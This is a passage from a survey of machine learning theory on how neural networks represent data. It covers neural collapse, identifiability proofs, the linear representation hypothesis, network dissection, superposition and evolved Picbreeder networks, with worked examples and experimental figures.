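The unconstrained features model cannot produce this structure, because it contains no images. In a real network, the hidden vectors come from layers that respond to the input, so traces of the differences between images can remain. Yang and colleagues saw the smaller clusters in ResNet and DenseNet networks but not in VGG networks, and some learning rates and weight penalties preserved the clusters better than others.

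The arrangement also changes during training. In the five-label experiment, it first reflected the ten original classes and later the five labels. Zhao and colleagues found a similar order in small transformers, the type of network behind language models. They invented a language with two colours and four shapes, in which each of the eight combinations was a separate label. Early in training, hidden vectors were more alike the more attributes their inputs shared, although nothing in the labels connected "red circle" with "red square". With enough capacity and time, the last layer moved towards a simplex, in which a vector's position depends only on its label. Traces of the shared attributes could remain in earlier layers. In this experiment, longer training made the last layer more regular but weakened the structure a person would recognise.

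### Collapse across several layers

Measurements show that the vectors of a class also draw together in intermediate layers, as *Provable Emergence of Deep Neural Collapse and Low-Rank Bias* (2024) notes. Súkeník, Lampert and Mondelli (2024), in *Neural Collapse versus Low-rank Bias*, showed that arranging the class means in the same regular frame in each of these layers is often not the best solution. They extended the model of free placement to several layers, with squared error as the loss. With only two layers or two classes, full collapse in every layer gives the lowest objective. But with three layers and at least ten classes, or at least four layers and six classes, they constructed an arrangement with a lower objective.

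A penalty on many layers favours low rank, meaning that the class means occupy few independent dimensions. When m matrices are multiplied together, the penalty for a dimension of strength s is proportional to s^(2/m), which is simply s for two matrices. A dimension at a tenth of full strength therefore adds a tenth of the full-strength penalty with two matrices, but about 40% of it with five. With more matrices, weak dimensions are penalised more heavily relative to their strength, which favours solutions with fewer of them.

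For ten classes, the construction by Súkeník and colleagues needs only five dimensions in the middle layers, where full collapse would need ten. There are exactly ten ways to choose two of the five dimensions, and each class gets one of these pairs. Every active unit therefore responds to four of the ten classes. These four need not have anything in common, because the model includes no images that could make some classes more alike than others. The code is efficient and highly symmetrical, but someone who looked at one unit alone would see it respond to four apparently unrelated classes.

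Gradient descent finds solutions of this kind. Súkeník and colleagues added a few layers to an image classifier and trained it on CIFAR10 with penalties like those in their theory. The class means in the middle layers had ranks of 5 or 6, and some runs produced the exact pair code. With ordinary weight decay, the effect on CIFAR10 was weaker and appeared only under a strong penalty, and the third added layer had rank 8 or 9. In every experiment, the vectors within each class still collapsed, as theory predicts for the last layer.

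Garrod and Keating (2024) extended the result to cross-entropy in *The Persistence of Neural Collapse Despite Low-Rank Bias*. They argue that full collapse still appears often because it is more common in the loss landscape than competing solutions. Súkeník and colleagues similarly found that wide layers and weak penalties led training towards full collapse even when a lower-rank solution had a lower loss. So training may not reach the arrangement that minimises the objective.

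### More classes than dimensions

A language model that predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) is a classifier with tens of thousands of classes. Its hidden vectors usually have far fewer dimensions than there are classes. K equally spaced points need at least K − 1 dimensions, so the classes cannot form a simplex, and the theorem of Zhu and colleagues does not apply.

Abrahao measured the arrangement in 14 language models from three families, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Abrahao grouped hidden vectors near the top of each model by the token that came next, and clustered the tokens into ten broad categories. If the vectors had collapsed, those followed by the same token would be nearly identical. In 13 of the models, differences among vectors with the same next token made up 79–91% of all variation, while differences between the broad categories made up only 4–12%.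 The exception, GPT-2 XL, had an unusual geometry, and its figures were 69% and 28%. The proportions showed no consistent trend with model size, so this does not look like a partial collapse that larger models would complete.

Abrahao proposes that the variation stores context. Two sentences may both continue with "dog", but "cat" might be almost as likely in one and impossible in the other, so the model needs different vectors for them. Abrahao proves for the simplest, binary case that the vectors in a category must spread out by at least a certain amount if context affects the choice between its tokens. In measurements across models, the distances between the average vectors of a category's tokens grew with the influence of context. But the total variation within a category showed no such relationship, so this test gives little direct support to this explanation of the 79–91%.

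Abrahao also tracked the broad categories through the training of Pythia, a family of models with public snapshots. The share of the variation that these categories accounted for rose to 15–21% within the first thousand steps, then fell to 5–7% by the middle of training. In four of the six model sizes, it then grew again by a factor of 1.5 to 1.8. In the toy languages of Zhao and colleagues, by contrast, the early structure faded and did not return.

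## Can it be proved that a network recovers the factors behind its data?

Neural collapse depends on the labels, so the arrangement it produces may contain nothing a person would recognise. Other theorists have asked whether training can force a network to recover the factors that produced its data, such as an object's size or colour. They call a representation identifiable if the data and the training objective determine it, except for a stated class of transformations. Unlabelled data alone do not make nonlinear factors identifiable. *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process* (Reizinger, Bizeul and colleagues, 2024) proves that ordinary class labels can supply the missing information if the data come from a particular kind of process.

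### A proof for classifiers

The theorem assumes the following data-generating process:

- Each class k has a fixed vector vₖ of length 1 in a space of d dimensions. The differences between these vectors span the space, which takes at least d + 1 classes.
- Each sample has a vector z of hidden factors, also of length 1. Within class k, the density of z is proportional to exp(κ vₖ·z), so vectors near vₖ are the most common. A larger κ packs them more tightly.
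- A continuous function g turns z into the data x = g(z), for example an image, and never gives two different vectors the same image.

The network receives x and the label, but never z. It computes a hidden vector f(x) of d numbers, and a linear readout gives class k the score β wₖ·f(x). Training minimises the cross-entropy.

Suppose the images show colour swatches, and the only factor is hue, an angle θ on the colour wheel, so that z = (cos θ, sin θ). The classes are red, green and blue, with vectors at 0°, 120° and 240°. With κ = 2, a yellow swatch at 60° is labelled "red" 49% of the time, "green" 49% and "blue" 2%. An orange swatch at 30° is labelled "red" about 83% of the time, "green" 15% and "blue" 3%. Although there are only three labels, each hue has its own set of probabilities, so a network with the lowest possible loss has to distinguish all the hues.

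For equally common classes, a short argument gives the general result:

1. By Bayes' rule, the true probability of class k for a sample with factors z is proportional to exp(κ vₖ·z).
2. The expected cross-entropy is lowest when the network's probabilities equal the true ones. The network's probability for class k is proportional to exp(β wₖ·f(x)).
3. Compare class k with some fixed class a by taking the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. The unknown constants cancel, which leaves β(wₖ − wₐ)·f(x) = κ(vₖ − vₐ)·z.
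4. Pick d classes for which the differences vₖ − vₐ are linearly independent. Solving the d equations gives f(x) = Az, where A is an invertible matrix that is the same for every sample.

So the hidden vectors equal the true factors up to a linear map. The swatches lie in hue order on a circle, or on an ellipse if A stretches it. Nonlinear maps, such as the one from (s, c) to (s, s·c) in the four-object example, cannot occur because no matrix produces them.

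The theorem is consistent with that example, in which labels for shape alone left colour unconstrained, because two classes give only one equation and recovering two factors requires two. Neural collapse is harder to reconcile with the theorem, because it erases the differences within a class that the theorem preserves. The results differ because the theorem assumes that classes overlap. A yellow swatch is labelled "red" half the time, so the network must get that probability right. In a standard training set, each image has one label, so a network can keep lowering its loss just by becoming more confident.

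The classes don't have to mean anything to people. Reizinger and colleagues first prove a version in which every training image has its own label. They conclude that almost any classification task is enough for a network to recover the factors, if the data fit the assumptions.

### How closely trained networks match the theorem

To test the theorem, Reizinger and colleagues generated artificial data and trained small networks to predict its class labels. They then fitted a linear map from the hidden vectors to the true factors and measured R², the share of the factors' variation that the map predicts on new samples. Their basic setting had 5 dimensions, 100 classes and κ = 10.

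| Setting | R² |
|---|---|
| Basic | 99.8% |
| 10 dimensions | 97.2% |
| 20 dimensions | 82.1% |
| 10 classes | 97.5% |
| Tighter classes (κ = 50) | 65.5% |
| Normal distribution within classes | 99.6% |
| Laplace distribution within classes | 85.4% |

The last two rows break the assumption about how samples spread within a class, but recovery was still good. Recovery was weaker with 20 dimensions, and a photograph can vary in many more ways than that. The worst result came from tight classes. Reizinger and colleagues suggest that this may reflect a known problem with samples crowding around the class centres. Tight classes also leave few samples with uncertain labels, which the argument above depends on.

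They then trained networks to classify objects in images with known factors, and tried to predict the other factors with a linear map. For object size in the Shapes 3D set, the correlation between predicted and true values was 0.21 from raw pixels and 0.99 from the hidden vectors of a ResNet-18. For one coordinate of position in a harder set, the correlation rose only from 0.44 to 0.71. The theorem does not fully explain these successes, because an object's category is only weakly related to its size or position, so learning to predict the category hardly requires the network to keep that information. The comparison with raw pixels also doesn't separate the effect of training from that of the network's design.

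In a test on ImageNet photographs, linear readouts from two trained classifiers predicted most of the factors that human annotators had marked, usually well above chance. But some of these factors, such as whether an image was unusually dark or bright, could also be read from the pixels or from an untrained network. Reizinger and colleagues accept that the annotated factors are probably not the true factors behind the images.

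### Predicting the next token

A language model scores each possible next token y by multiplying the hidden vector f(x) of the context x by a readout vector w_y. A simple case shows how this could produce a direction for a concept. Suppose the only concept is whether a text is in English or French, and the context affects the next token only through the language. Suppose also that "the" occurs only in English and "le" only in French. The probability of "le" is then the probability that the text is French, multiplied by the frequency of "le" in French, and the same goes for "the" in English. If the model predicts perfectly,

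(w_le − w_the)·f(x) = log [p(French | x) / p(English | x)] + constant.

The hidden vector's value along the direction w_le − w_the is the logarithm of the odds that the text is French, plus a constant. Without the constant, the value is 2.2 when the probability of French is 90%, and 4.6 when it is 99%.

Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, prove a much more general result. They assume that text arises from any number of discrete concepts, which may influence one another in any way. Under certain conditions, a model that predicts the next token perfectly has hidden vectors

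f(x) ≈ A[log p(cᵢ | x)]ᵢ + b,

where cᵢ runs through every possible combination of the concepts' values. The hidden vector is thus a linear function of how probable each combination is, given the context.

The proof requires the context and next token together to almost determine the concepts. According to Liu and colleagues, earlier proofs, including one by Jiang and colleagues in 2024, required them to determine the concepts completely. There must also be enough tokens for their readout vectors to differ in every dimension of the hidden space. If the text leaves any doubt about the concepts, those tokens must differ very little in the concepts they suggest.

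The matrix A also loses a lot of information, because twenty yes-or-no concepts have more than a million combinations, while a hidden vector has perhaps a few thousand numbers. The formula makes the relation linear, but that alone does not ensure that each concept can be read out separately.

### The linear representation hypothesis

Theorems of this kind offer an explanation for the linear representation hypothesis, which interpretability researchers reached by experiment. The weak form of the hypothesis is that some directions in a network's activations correspond to features a person can interpret. There is plenty of evidence for this, such as word vectors in which the step from "woman" to "man" is close to the step from "queen" to "king". *From superposition to sparse codes* (Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result in an image network, whose hidden vector for a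 picture of an elephant and a pink ball was close to the sum of its vectors for separate pictures of the elephant and the ball. A statistical test over ten examples supported this additivity in the network's vectors, but not in the pixels.

The strong form is that every feature has its own single direction, and that an activation vector is only a sum of these features. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, write the second part as h = Σ emb(Cᵢ), where emb(Cᵢ) is a fixed vector for concept Cᵢ and the sum covers the concepts present.

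Circular features, such as hue, the direction an object faces and the day of the week, are a problem for the strong form. Any continuous map from a loop to a line sends two different points of the loop to the same place, so one direction cannot give each value its own position. Two directions can, as with the swatches, where the network recovers cos θ and sin θ but no linear readout gives θ itself. Engels and colleagues argued in 2024 that some features of language models are not linear, and Reizinger and colleagues left periodic factors out of their tests on images with known factors partly for this reason.

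Even a feature with a beginning and an end may need several directions. If a model placed years along a straight line, a linear readout could separate the years before 1970 from those after, but it could not pick out the 1970s, because that takes two cuts and a linear readout makes only one. If the years lie on a curve, a single straight cut can separate a stretch in the middle from both ends. Modell (2026), in *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, found such a curve in the activations of Llama 2-7b, a language model, for the titles of 29,503 songs, films and books released between 1950 and 2020. The curve bent through several dimensions in a way that let linear readouts roughly separate the decades. Adding vectors that followed the curve also shifted the release years the model gave, so the model was using this structure.

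Modell considers such curves compatible with the linear representation hypothesis, since useful information can still be read out along straight directions. This is true of the weak form of the hypothesis. But someone who expects one direction per concept would find several directions for time and might not realise that they represent the same concept.

A sum of concepts also loses their order. "Cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" contain the same three concepts, so the strong form gives them the same vector. One remedy is a separate concept for each pairing, such as "cats as subject", but the number of pairings soon becomes enormous. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, propose that networks combine a vector for the word with a vector for its role by multiplying every number in one by every number in the other. Let cats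 be (1, 0), dogs (0, 1), subject (1, 0) and object (0, 1), and leave out the verb. With words as rows and roles as columns, the two sentences become

| | "Cats chase dogs": subject | object | "Dogs chase cats": subject | object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cats | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| dogs | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

whereas plain addition gives (1, 1) for both.

McCoy and colleagues report structure of this kind in seven language models. In one experiment, they edited a model's representation of a sentence about a clever doctor who helped a lawyer, moving "clever" from the subject to the object. The model then behaved as if the lawyer were the clever one. Such formulas do not always fit closely. For simple sentences, Zhang and McCoy found that they explained over 90% of the variation in models built to represent whole sentences, but the figure for general language models was only guaranteed to be above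 60%. Still, the structure is highly organised, and a linear readout can recover which word fills which role. Because of this structure, a list of directions, one for each concept, would be an incomplete description of the network.

### Directions that later layers ignore

A network may separate its inputs along a direction and then not use the difference. In *The Linear Centroids Hypothesis*, Walker, Humayun and colleagues (2026) give a lemma that, in ReLU networks, separation along a direction at some layer is necessary but not sufficient for two sets of inputs to count as distinct features. It is not sufficient because the next layer's weights for that direction could all be zero, which would remove the difference. The proof that separation is necessary is less secure, because it assumes that some single neuron is active for one set and not for the other. A network could also treat the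 sets differently through a combination of neurons.

To show that the problem arises in practice, Walker and colleagues gave each of a set of small pictures of clothes one of ten colours and trained networks to name the garment. When they chose the colours at random, so that colour didn't help with the task, a linear probe could still read the colour from the activations.

They propose looking for directions among "centroids" instead. For a given input, the centroid of part of a network measures how much a slight change in each number going into that part would change the sum of its outputs. Probes on centroids could detect colour only to the extent that it was relevant to the garment. The method misses changes in two outputs that cancel each other, because they don't change the sum.

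This objection does not apply to the layer that the classifier theorem describes. The readout weights there must respond to every factor, or step 4 of the argument would fail, so a change in any factor changes the class probabilities. The objection does apply to the experiments that read size and position from classifiers trained on category, because those networks may have kept the information without using it.

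### Networks that are close to the optimum

The theorems describe a network with the lowest possible loss, but real training stops short of that. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues prove in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025) that a network close to the optimum need not have a representation close to the ideal one.

The construction swaps clusters. Suppose a classifier has two hidden dimensions and places cats in the east, dogs in the north, trucks in the west and ships in the south. Each hidden vector has length 1, and each class's readout vector has length 10 and points in the same direction as that class's hidden vectors. For a picture of a cat, the scores are 10 for cat, 0 for dog and ship, and −10 for truck. The probability of "dog" is about 0.005%, and that of "truck" is far smaller.

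Swapping the positions of dogs and trucks gives a second network that assigns every picture's correct class exactly the same probability as the first, so its loss is identical. The two networks differ only in which wrong answers are very unlikely and which are extremely unlikely. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the usual measure of difference between their outputs, is about 0.0005, because it weights each difference by the probability of the answer. Yet no linear map turns one arrangement into the other, because cats and trucks are opposite each other in the first network and neighbours in the second.

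Longer readout vectors make the outputs even more alike without changing the hidden vectors. Nielsen and colleagues built pairs of this type and increased the readout vectors' length from 3 to 18. The KL divergence between the outputs fell from 0.89 to 0.0001, while the linear similarity between the hidden vectors, on a scale from 0 to 1, never rose above 0.001.

If two networks each held an invertible linear copy of the true factors, they would be linear copies of each other. So if two networks are not linear copies of each other, at least one has failed to recover the factors, even though its loss can be arbitrarily close to the minimum. Nielsen and colleagues explicitly apply this warning to the theorem of Reizinger and colleagues, and suggest that a practical guarantee may need further assumptions.

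How often training produces such pairs is less clear. Nielsen and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR10 with only two hidden dimensions. In one network the truck cluster lay between cars and ships, and in another between cars and horses. Their test losses were nearly equal, at 1.19 and 1.18, and their linear similarity was 0.55. But the KL divergence between their outputs was about 1.1, so the networks performed similarly without producing similar output probabilities. Two dimensions also force ten classes into a ring, where the order of neighbours matters. If the classes sit at the corners of a full simplex, any reshuffling of the corners is a linear map, so swapping classes cannot make the representations linearly dissimilar. Language models have too many tokens for a simplex, so this argument does not apply to them.

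Nielsen and colleagues also found that, on a simple artificial task, wider networks had more similar outputs and hidden vectors from one training run to the next. They define a stricter distance between output distributions, which compares the logarithms of the probabilities and so gives more weight to unlikely answers. A small distance by this measure does guarantee similar hidden vectors, but their CIFAR10 networks were too far apart for the guarantee to apply. All these results concern the last hidden layer, and identifiability is still an open problem for earlier layers.

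### Which factors does a network recover?

Even a perfect network recovers the factors only up to the unknown matrix A. Let the factors again be shape s and colour c, and suppose the two hidden units hold a = 2s + c and b = s − c. Each unit responds to both shape and colour, so someone who examined the units one at a time would find neither factor. Both can still be computed from the two units together, since (a + b)/3 = s and (a − 2b)/3 = c, but the theorem does not give these weights. A researcher who already knows the shape and colour of some examples can find the weights with a probe. Without such examples, the researcher needs another assumption. One option is to assume the conditions under which linear independent component analysis can undo the mixing.

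Klindt and colleagues instead assume that only a few factors are present in any one input. This also allows for superposition, whereas the classifier theorem assumes the right number of dimensions from the start. Sparse coding, the idea behind sparse autoencoders, then recovers the factors under suitable conditions, though not their order. They treat the factors' interpretability to people as a separate, optional assumption, and propose measuring it afterwards.

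They also concede that it is "somewhat controversial" to suppose that a fixed set of factors generated the data. As an alternative, they treat factors as properties that some function extracts from the data. These properties need not account for everything in an image. The mathematics is much the same, but someone still has to specify the properties.

In the classifier theorem, the assumed distribution determines which factors the network recovers. They are whatever coordinates make each class a round cluster, with all the clusters equally tight. The proof doesn't depend on what the coordinates mean. If the classes formed such clusters in a space whose axes were shape and the scrambled property s·c, a perfectly trained network would recover s·c as faithfully as shape. Whether people would recognise the recovered factors therefore depends on the data. Tests with known factors can only partly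 answer that question, because researchers build them from factors they can already name.

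## Why do some single units match a human concept?

A proof that a network recovers the factors behind its data up to an unknown matrix gives no reason to expect any single unit to match one factor. Researchers still kept reporting units that seemed to detect one thing, such as bicycle wheels or table lamps, usually based on the few images that activated each unit most.

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues tried the same test on random directions. They collected the images that most activated individual units in the upper layers of a digit classifier and of AlexNet, then the images that most activated random weighted combinations of those units. The images for a random direction appeared to have as much in common as those for a single unit. The researchers concluded that the layer's space as a whole, rather than its individual units, contains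 the meaning.

### Scoring units against labelled images

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, used a score instead of judging by eye whether a unit matches a concept. They merged several image collections into one dataset, Broden, with labels for 1,197 concepts across scenes, objects, parts, materials, textures and colours. Most of the labels apply to individual pixels, so a black pixel on a cat's leg counts as "cat", "leg" and "black".

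A unit in an image network applies the same weights at every position, so its activations form a map of where in the image it is active. Bau and colleagues kept only the top 0.5% of each unit's activations across the dataset and compared the regions they covered with the regions labelled for each concept. The score for a unit and a concept is the area that both cover divided by the area that at least one covers, with each area summed over the images. A unit counts as a detector for its best-scoring concept if the score exceeds 0.04.

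This threshold is low. If a unit marks 1,000 pixels and lamps cover 1,000, an overlap of 77 pixels is enough to count the unit as a lamp detector. Other thresholds changed the number of detectors but not the ranking of networks. The method also misses any unit that matches a concept outside Broden's vocabulary.

Human raters partly supported the automatic labels. In AlexNet's last convolutional layer, raters accepted a human-written description for 194 of the 256 units. For those units, a second group of raters found the human descriptions apt in 91% of cases and the automatic labels in 71%. In the first layer, the figures were 82% and 37%.

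### Rotating the layer

Bau and colleagues applied a random rotation to the 256 units in the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained to classify scenes, and the number of distinct concepts that matched a unit fell by 80%. They also tried partial rotations, and the number fell further the more they rotated the layer. A rotation doesn't change the network's output if the next layer undoes it. If Szegedy and colleagues were right, the rotated layer should have matched about as many concepts as the original, though perhaps different ones.

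The longer version of the study, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, also tests whether a network could learn from the rotated layer. The researchers froze the lower layers and retrained the upper ones from scratch. Accuracy reached 51.7% with the rotation and 51.9% without it, so the readable axes gave the upper layers almost no advantage. Rotation also reduced the number of matching concepts in AlexNets trained on two other datasets.

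The study also suggests why random directions had looked convincing. For some concepts, such as heads, the images that most activated a rotated direction looked highly consistent, but the direction scored lower over the whole dataset than the best single unit. A few top images show only the extreme end of a direction's behaviour. Szegedy and colleagues were still partly right, since the rotated directions matched about a fifth as many concepts as the original units.

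These figures come from image networks designed between about 2012 and 2016. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020) found matching units in image generators as well as classifiers. But Elhage and colleagues report that neurons corresponding to a clean feature are rare in large language models. A good explanation must therefore account for mixed units as well as readable ones.

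### Why the axes are special

ReLU acts on each unit separately, so its result depends on which axes it acts along. This makes the units' axes different from other directions. For example, ReLU turns the vector (1, −1) into (1, 0). But if we first rotate the vector by 45 degrees, to (1.41, 0), ReLU leaves it unchanged, and rotating it back gives (1, −1) again.

Elhage and colleagues call such axes a privileged basis. Word vectors have none, and neither does a transformer's residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output. There is no reason to expect a single coordinate in either to match a concept better than any other direction does. Where a privileged basis exists, it favours features that line up with units, but other pressures can outweigh this effect.

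If the activation function causes the alignment, activations should align with different directions when the function singles out different directions. *The Spotlight Resonance Method* (2025) tested this by training networks with such functions. The networks' activations clustered around the new directions instead of the individual units. This is direct evidence that the activation function causes the alignment, but it doesn't show that the directions represent anything a person would recognise.

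*Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (2026) tests whether a language model's axes are special by comparing its coordinates with those of another model, or with brain scans of people reading, while gradually rotating the first model's axes. If the coordinates were arbitrary, rotation would make no difference. If each one had an exact counterpart, the original axes would match as well as the best possible axes. In essentially every comparison, the original axes matched better than randomly rotated ones, so they aren't arbitrary, but worse than the best possible axes, so they don't correspond one-to-one.

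### The cost of mixing factors

A privileged basis doesn't explain why a unit would represent one factor rather than a mixture. One explanation comes from neuroscience, where theorists have long supposed that brains keep their activity low. Whittington, Dorrell and colleagues (2022) prove in *Disentanglement with Biological Constraints* that each unit in a layer with the least possible activity represents at most one factor, if activations cannot be negative and certain other conditions hold.

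In the simplest version of the theorem, unit j has activation zⱼ = Σₖ Mⱼₖeₖ + bⱼ. The factors eₖ are independent, with mean zero and equal variance, and each ranges from −a to a. The theorem assumes that the layer's total variance is fixed, so the network cannot reduce its energy use by setting every activation to zero.

1. To keep zⱼ from going negative, the constant bⱼ must offset the lowest value the sum can take. Independent factors can all reach their worst values together, so bⱼ must be at least a Σₖ|Mⱼₖ|.
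2. The average of zⱼ² is the variance of zⱼ plus bⱼ². Since the total variance is fixed, only the sum of the bⱼ² can change.
3. For each unit, (Σₖ|Mⱼₖ|)² is at least Σₖ Mⱼₖ², with equality only if at most one weight is non-zero. The fixed variance also fixes the total of the Mⱼₖ², so activity is lowest when no unit mixes factors.

A second theorem covers networks that receive only a linear mixture of the factors and must reproduce it. Whittington and colleagues later corrected the theorem because the published statement omitted conditions that the result needs, including the assumption that the code is linear in the factors.

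*Complete or Sparse* (2026) proves a related result for networks with nonnegative activations and exactly as many units as factors. Among those with the lowest possible cross-entropy, the network with the least activity gives each unit one factor, multiplied by a positive constant. This would exclude mixtures like 2s + c and s − c, which the classifier theorem allows. *Convex Efficient Coding* (2026) shows that, for a related family of problems, the best pattern of similarities between inputs determines the individual units' responses if they differ enough from one another.

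The theory does not require the factors to be independent. In *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations*, Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues (2024) derive an exact condition for single units to represent single factors in linear autoencoders, networks that reproduce their input through a hidden layer. The condition depends mainly on whether the factors reach their extreme values together.

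Take the four coloured shapes again, with s and c equal to +1 or −1, so that every combination of extremes occurs. Now compare them with a dot that sits one step left, right, above or below a centre point. It is never at the extreme of both coordinates at once. A layer can give each factor its own unit, or it can rotate the code by 45 degrees so that both units mix the two factors. Adding the smallest constants that keep activations from going negative gives these average energies:

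| Inputs | One factor per unit | Mixed units |
|---|---|---|
| Shapes: (±1, ±1) | 4 | 6 |
| Dot: (±1, 0) and (0, ±1) | 3 | 2 |

Separate units are more efficient for the shapes, but mixed units are more efficient for the dot, even though both pairs of factors are uncorrelated. Dorrell and colleagues also state their condition geometrically. In both examples, the best code keeps the factors apart if the outline of the data encloses a circle of radius 1 centred on the average input. The square of shapes encloses this circle, but the dot's diamond does not. Removing a single point from one of their datasets switched the best code from separate to mixed.

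The theory does not favour readable factors, because s and s·c also fill all four corners of a square. If the readout needed s and s·c, the most efficient layer would have a unit for s·c.

### Tests of the efficiency theory

Whittington and colleagues trained small networks on artificial data with six hidden factors. In networks without nonlinear layers, the units separated the factors only when the researchers used nonnegative activations, a penalty on activity and a penalty on weights together. A penalty that encouraged sparse activity did not have the same effect. In deeper networks with nonlinearly distorted inputs, units in the early layers mixed the factors and units in the later layers separated them. This fits the theory, since the factors become linear only near the output.

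Dorrell and colleagues also tested their condition outside the linear case. Each image had one lit pixel, and a network had to report which of nine regions the pixel was in and which of nine positions it held within that region. When all combinations occurred, units specialised in either region or position. Removing combinations at the corners of the range made units increasingly respond to a mix of both, whereas removing those along the diagonal did not. Correlating the two factors without narrowing their range also caused less mixing than removing corners to make the factors equally dependent. An earlier theory based on statistical independence would not have predicted this.

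It is less certain that this applies to ordinary networks. Engineers commonly use ReLU and weight decay, which resemble two of the constraints, but they seldom penalise activity directly. Nobody has a list of the true factors behind photographs, so it is hard to check whether the range of those factors meets the condition.

### More features than units

The efficiency theorems assume at least as many units as factors. Elhage and colleagues built their toy model of superposition to study what happens when a layer has too little room. Each input x is a list of n artificial features. Each feature is zero with probability S and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list to m numbers, with m smaller than n, and tries to rebuild it:

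h = Wx,  x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b).

Training minimises the squared errors, with each feature weighted by its importance Iᵢ:

L = Σₓ Σᵢ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)².

Column i of W is the direction for feature i. If its length is close to zero, the network has dropped the feature. If its length is close to 1, the network has kept the feature. A kept feature has its own dimension if its direction is perpendicular to all the others. Otherwise, it shares a dimension with other features.

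When a network has only two dimensions for five features, how many it represents depends on how often the features are absent. If all the features are always present, the network gives the two most important ones a dimension each and drops the rest. If each feature is absent 80% of the time, it represents the four most important as two pairs, with the members of each pair pointing in opposite directions. If each is absent 90% of the time, it represents all five, arranged as the corners of a pentagon.

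We can work out the smallest case, two features and one dimension, by hand. Let p = 1 − S be the chance that a feature is present, and let I ≤ 1 be the second feature's importance relative to the first.

- **Drop the second feature.** The first comes back perfectly. The network's best guess for the second is always its average, which costs I(p/3 − p²/4).
- **Share the dimension.** With W = (1, −1) and b = 0, h equals x₁ − x₂. A positive h restores the first feature and a negative h the second, so there is no error unless both are present. Both are then wrong by the smaller of the two values, which costs (1 + I)p²/6 on average.

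Sharing gives a lower loss when p is below 4I/(2 + 5I). Two equally important features should therefore share if each is present less than 57% of the time, but if the second is only a tenth as important, the threshold falls to 16%. It falls because sharing also damages the more important feature whenever both are present. Elhage and colleagues compared the same options mathematically and found that trained networks switched abruptly between them, roughly where the calculation predicted. Without the final ReLU, sharing never lowers the loss, because each feature then disturbs the other even when it appears alone.

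One can rotate the hidden layer of this model freely, so it cannot show whether features line up with units. Elhage and colleagues therefore added a ReLU to the hidden layer. They used ten features of unequal importance and five units, and kept the best of 1,000 trained networks for each setting:

| How often each feature is present | Units with a single feature |
|---|---|
| 50% or more | 5 of 5 |
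| 20–50% | 3 |
| 15% | 2 |
| 12% | 1 |
| 8% or less | 0 |

The same layer can thus contain both readable and mixed units, and the most important features are the last to lose their own units. One weakness of this version is that the hidden ReLU does nothing useful, and training pushes the network to avoid it. Elhage and colleagues then trained a network to compute absolute values, which does require ReLU. With three features and six units, each unit represented either the positive or the negative side of one feature.

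Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2025), in *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*, trained pairs of toy models that differed only in their random starting weights. The models had 64 features, each present 10% of the time, and 8, 16 or 32 units. The researchers compared how units in the two models combined the features that both had learned. For almost every unit, the best match in the other model had a correlation below 0.5. So two networks can represent the same features even when the features that share a unit are grouped by chance, and a person is unlikely to find a common theme in such a unit.

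### Back to the image networks

If units respond to several concepts because their layer has too few units, wider layers should have more readable ones. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* reports that tripling the last convolutional layer of a modified AlexNet from 256 to 768 units produced many more distinct concept detectors, with about the same accuracy. Widening it to 1,024 or 2,048 units did not add significantly more. The initial increase gives the idea some support but is not decisive, because more units give more chances to match a concept even if no unit responds to fewer concepts.

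A privileged basis alone cannot explain the differences between networks. Batch normalisation, which keeps the scale of each unit's activations steady during training, sharply reduced the number of detectors in AlexNet, although ReLU still acted on every unit. The study suggests that the steadier scale makes it easier for training to rotate the axes. But ResNet and DenseNet, which also use batch normalisation, matched more concepts than the other networks compared. They are also much deeper, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of batch normalisation.

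The task also affects which concepts appear. Networks trained to recognise scenes developed more object detectors than networks trained to recognise objects, probably because a scene contains many objects that help identify it. A network trained to add colour to black-and-white pictures developed almost no colour detectors, since its inputs had no colour. Whittington and colleagues' theory similarly predicts separate units only for factors that the readout needs.

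## Do networks that behave alike work alike inside?

Longon and colleagues found in toy models that two networks that start from different random weights can learn the same features but mix them differently across their units. The differences can be much larger. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares pairs of networks that draw almost exactly the same picture. A person can follow many of the steps in one network of each pair, but almost none in the other.

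### Two ways to draw a skull

The readable networks come from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures. The site showed 15 pictures at a time. A visitor chose one or more as parents, and the site made the next generation by randomly changing the networks that drew them. Visitors could publish a picture for others to breed from. Nobody set a target. Most networks of this type draw shapeless blobs, but visitors found thousands of interesting pictures, including a skull, a butterfly and an apple.

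Each picture has its own small network. It takes a pixel's horizontal position, vertical position and distance from the centre, and outputs that pixel's hue, saturation and brightness. The finished picture therefore shows the network's output for every input. The activations of each hidden unit also form a picture, so a researcher can see everything the unit does. Nobody could do this for a language model, which has far too many possible inputs.

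Some units apply a bell-shaped function, 2exp(−z²) − 1, which has the same value at z and −z. If z is the horizontal position, the unit's picture is symmetrical, and so is anything that later units compute from it alone. The breeding algorithm, NEAT, starts with very small networks and adds units and connections over generations, so later features can build on an early symmetrical one.

Evolved networks have irregular wiring, in which a unit may feed another several layers further on. Kumar and colleagues converted them to a standard layered form by sorting the units into layers and adding units that pass a value along unchanged wherever a connection skips a layer. The converted network does the same calculation. They then gave the same layered network new random weights and trained it by gradient descent for 100,000 steps to match the colours of all 256 × 256 pixels. The trained network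 reproduced the picture almost perfectly. Without the conversion, three attempts to train the skull network all got stuck.

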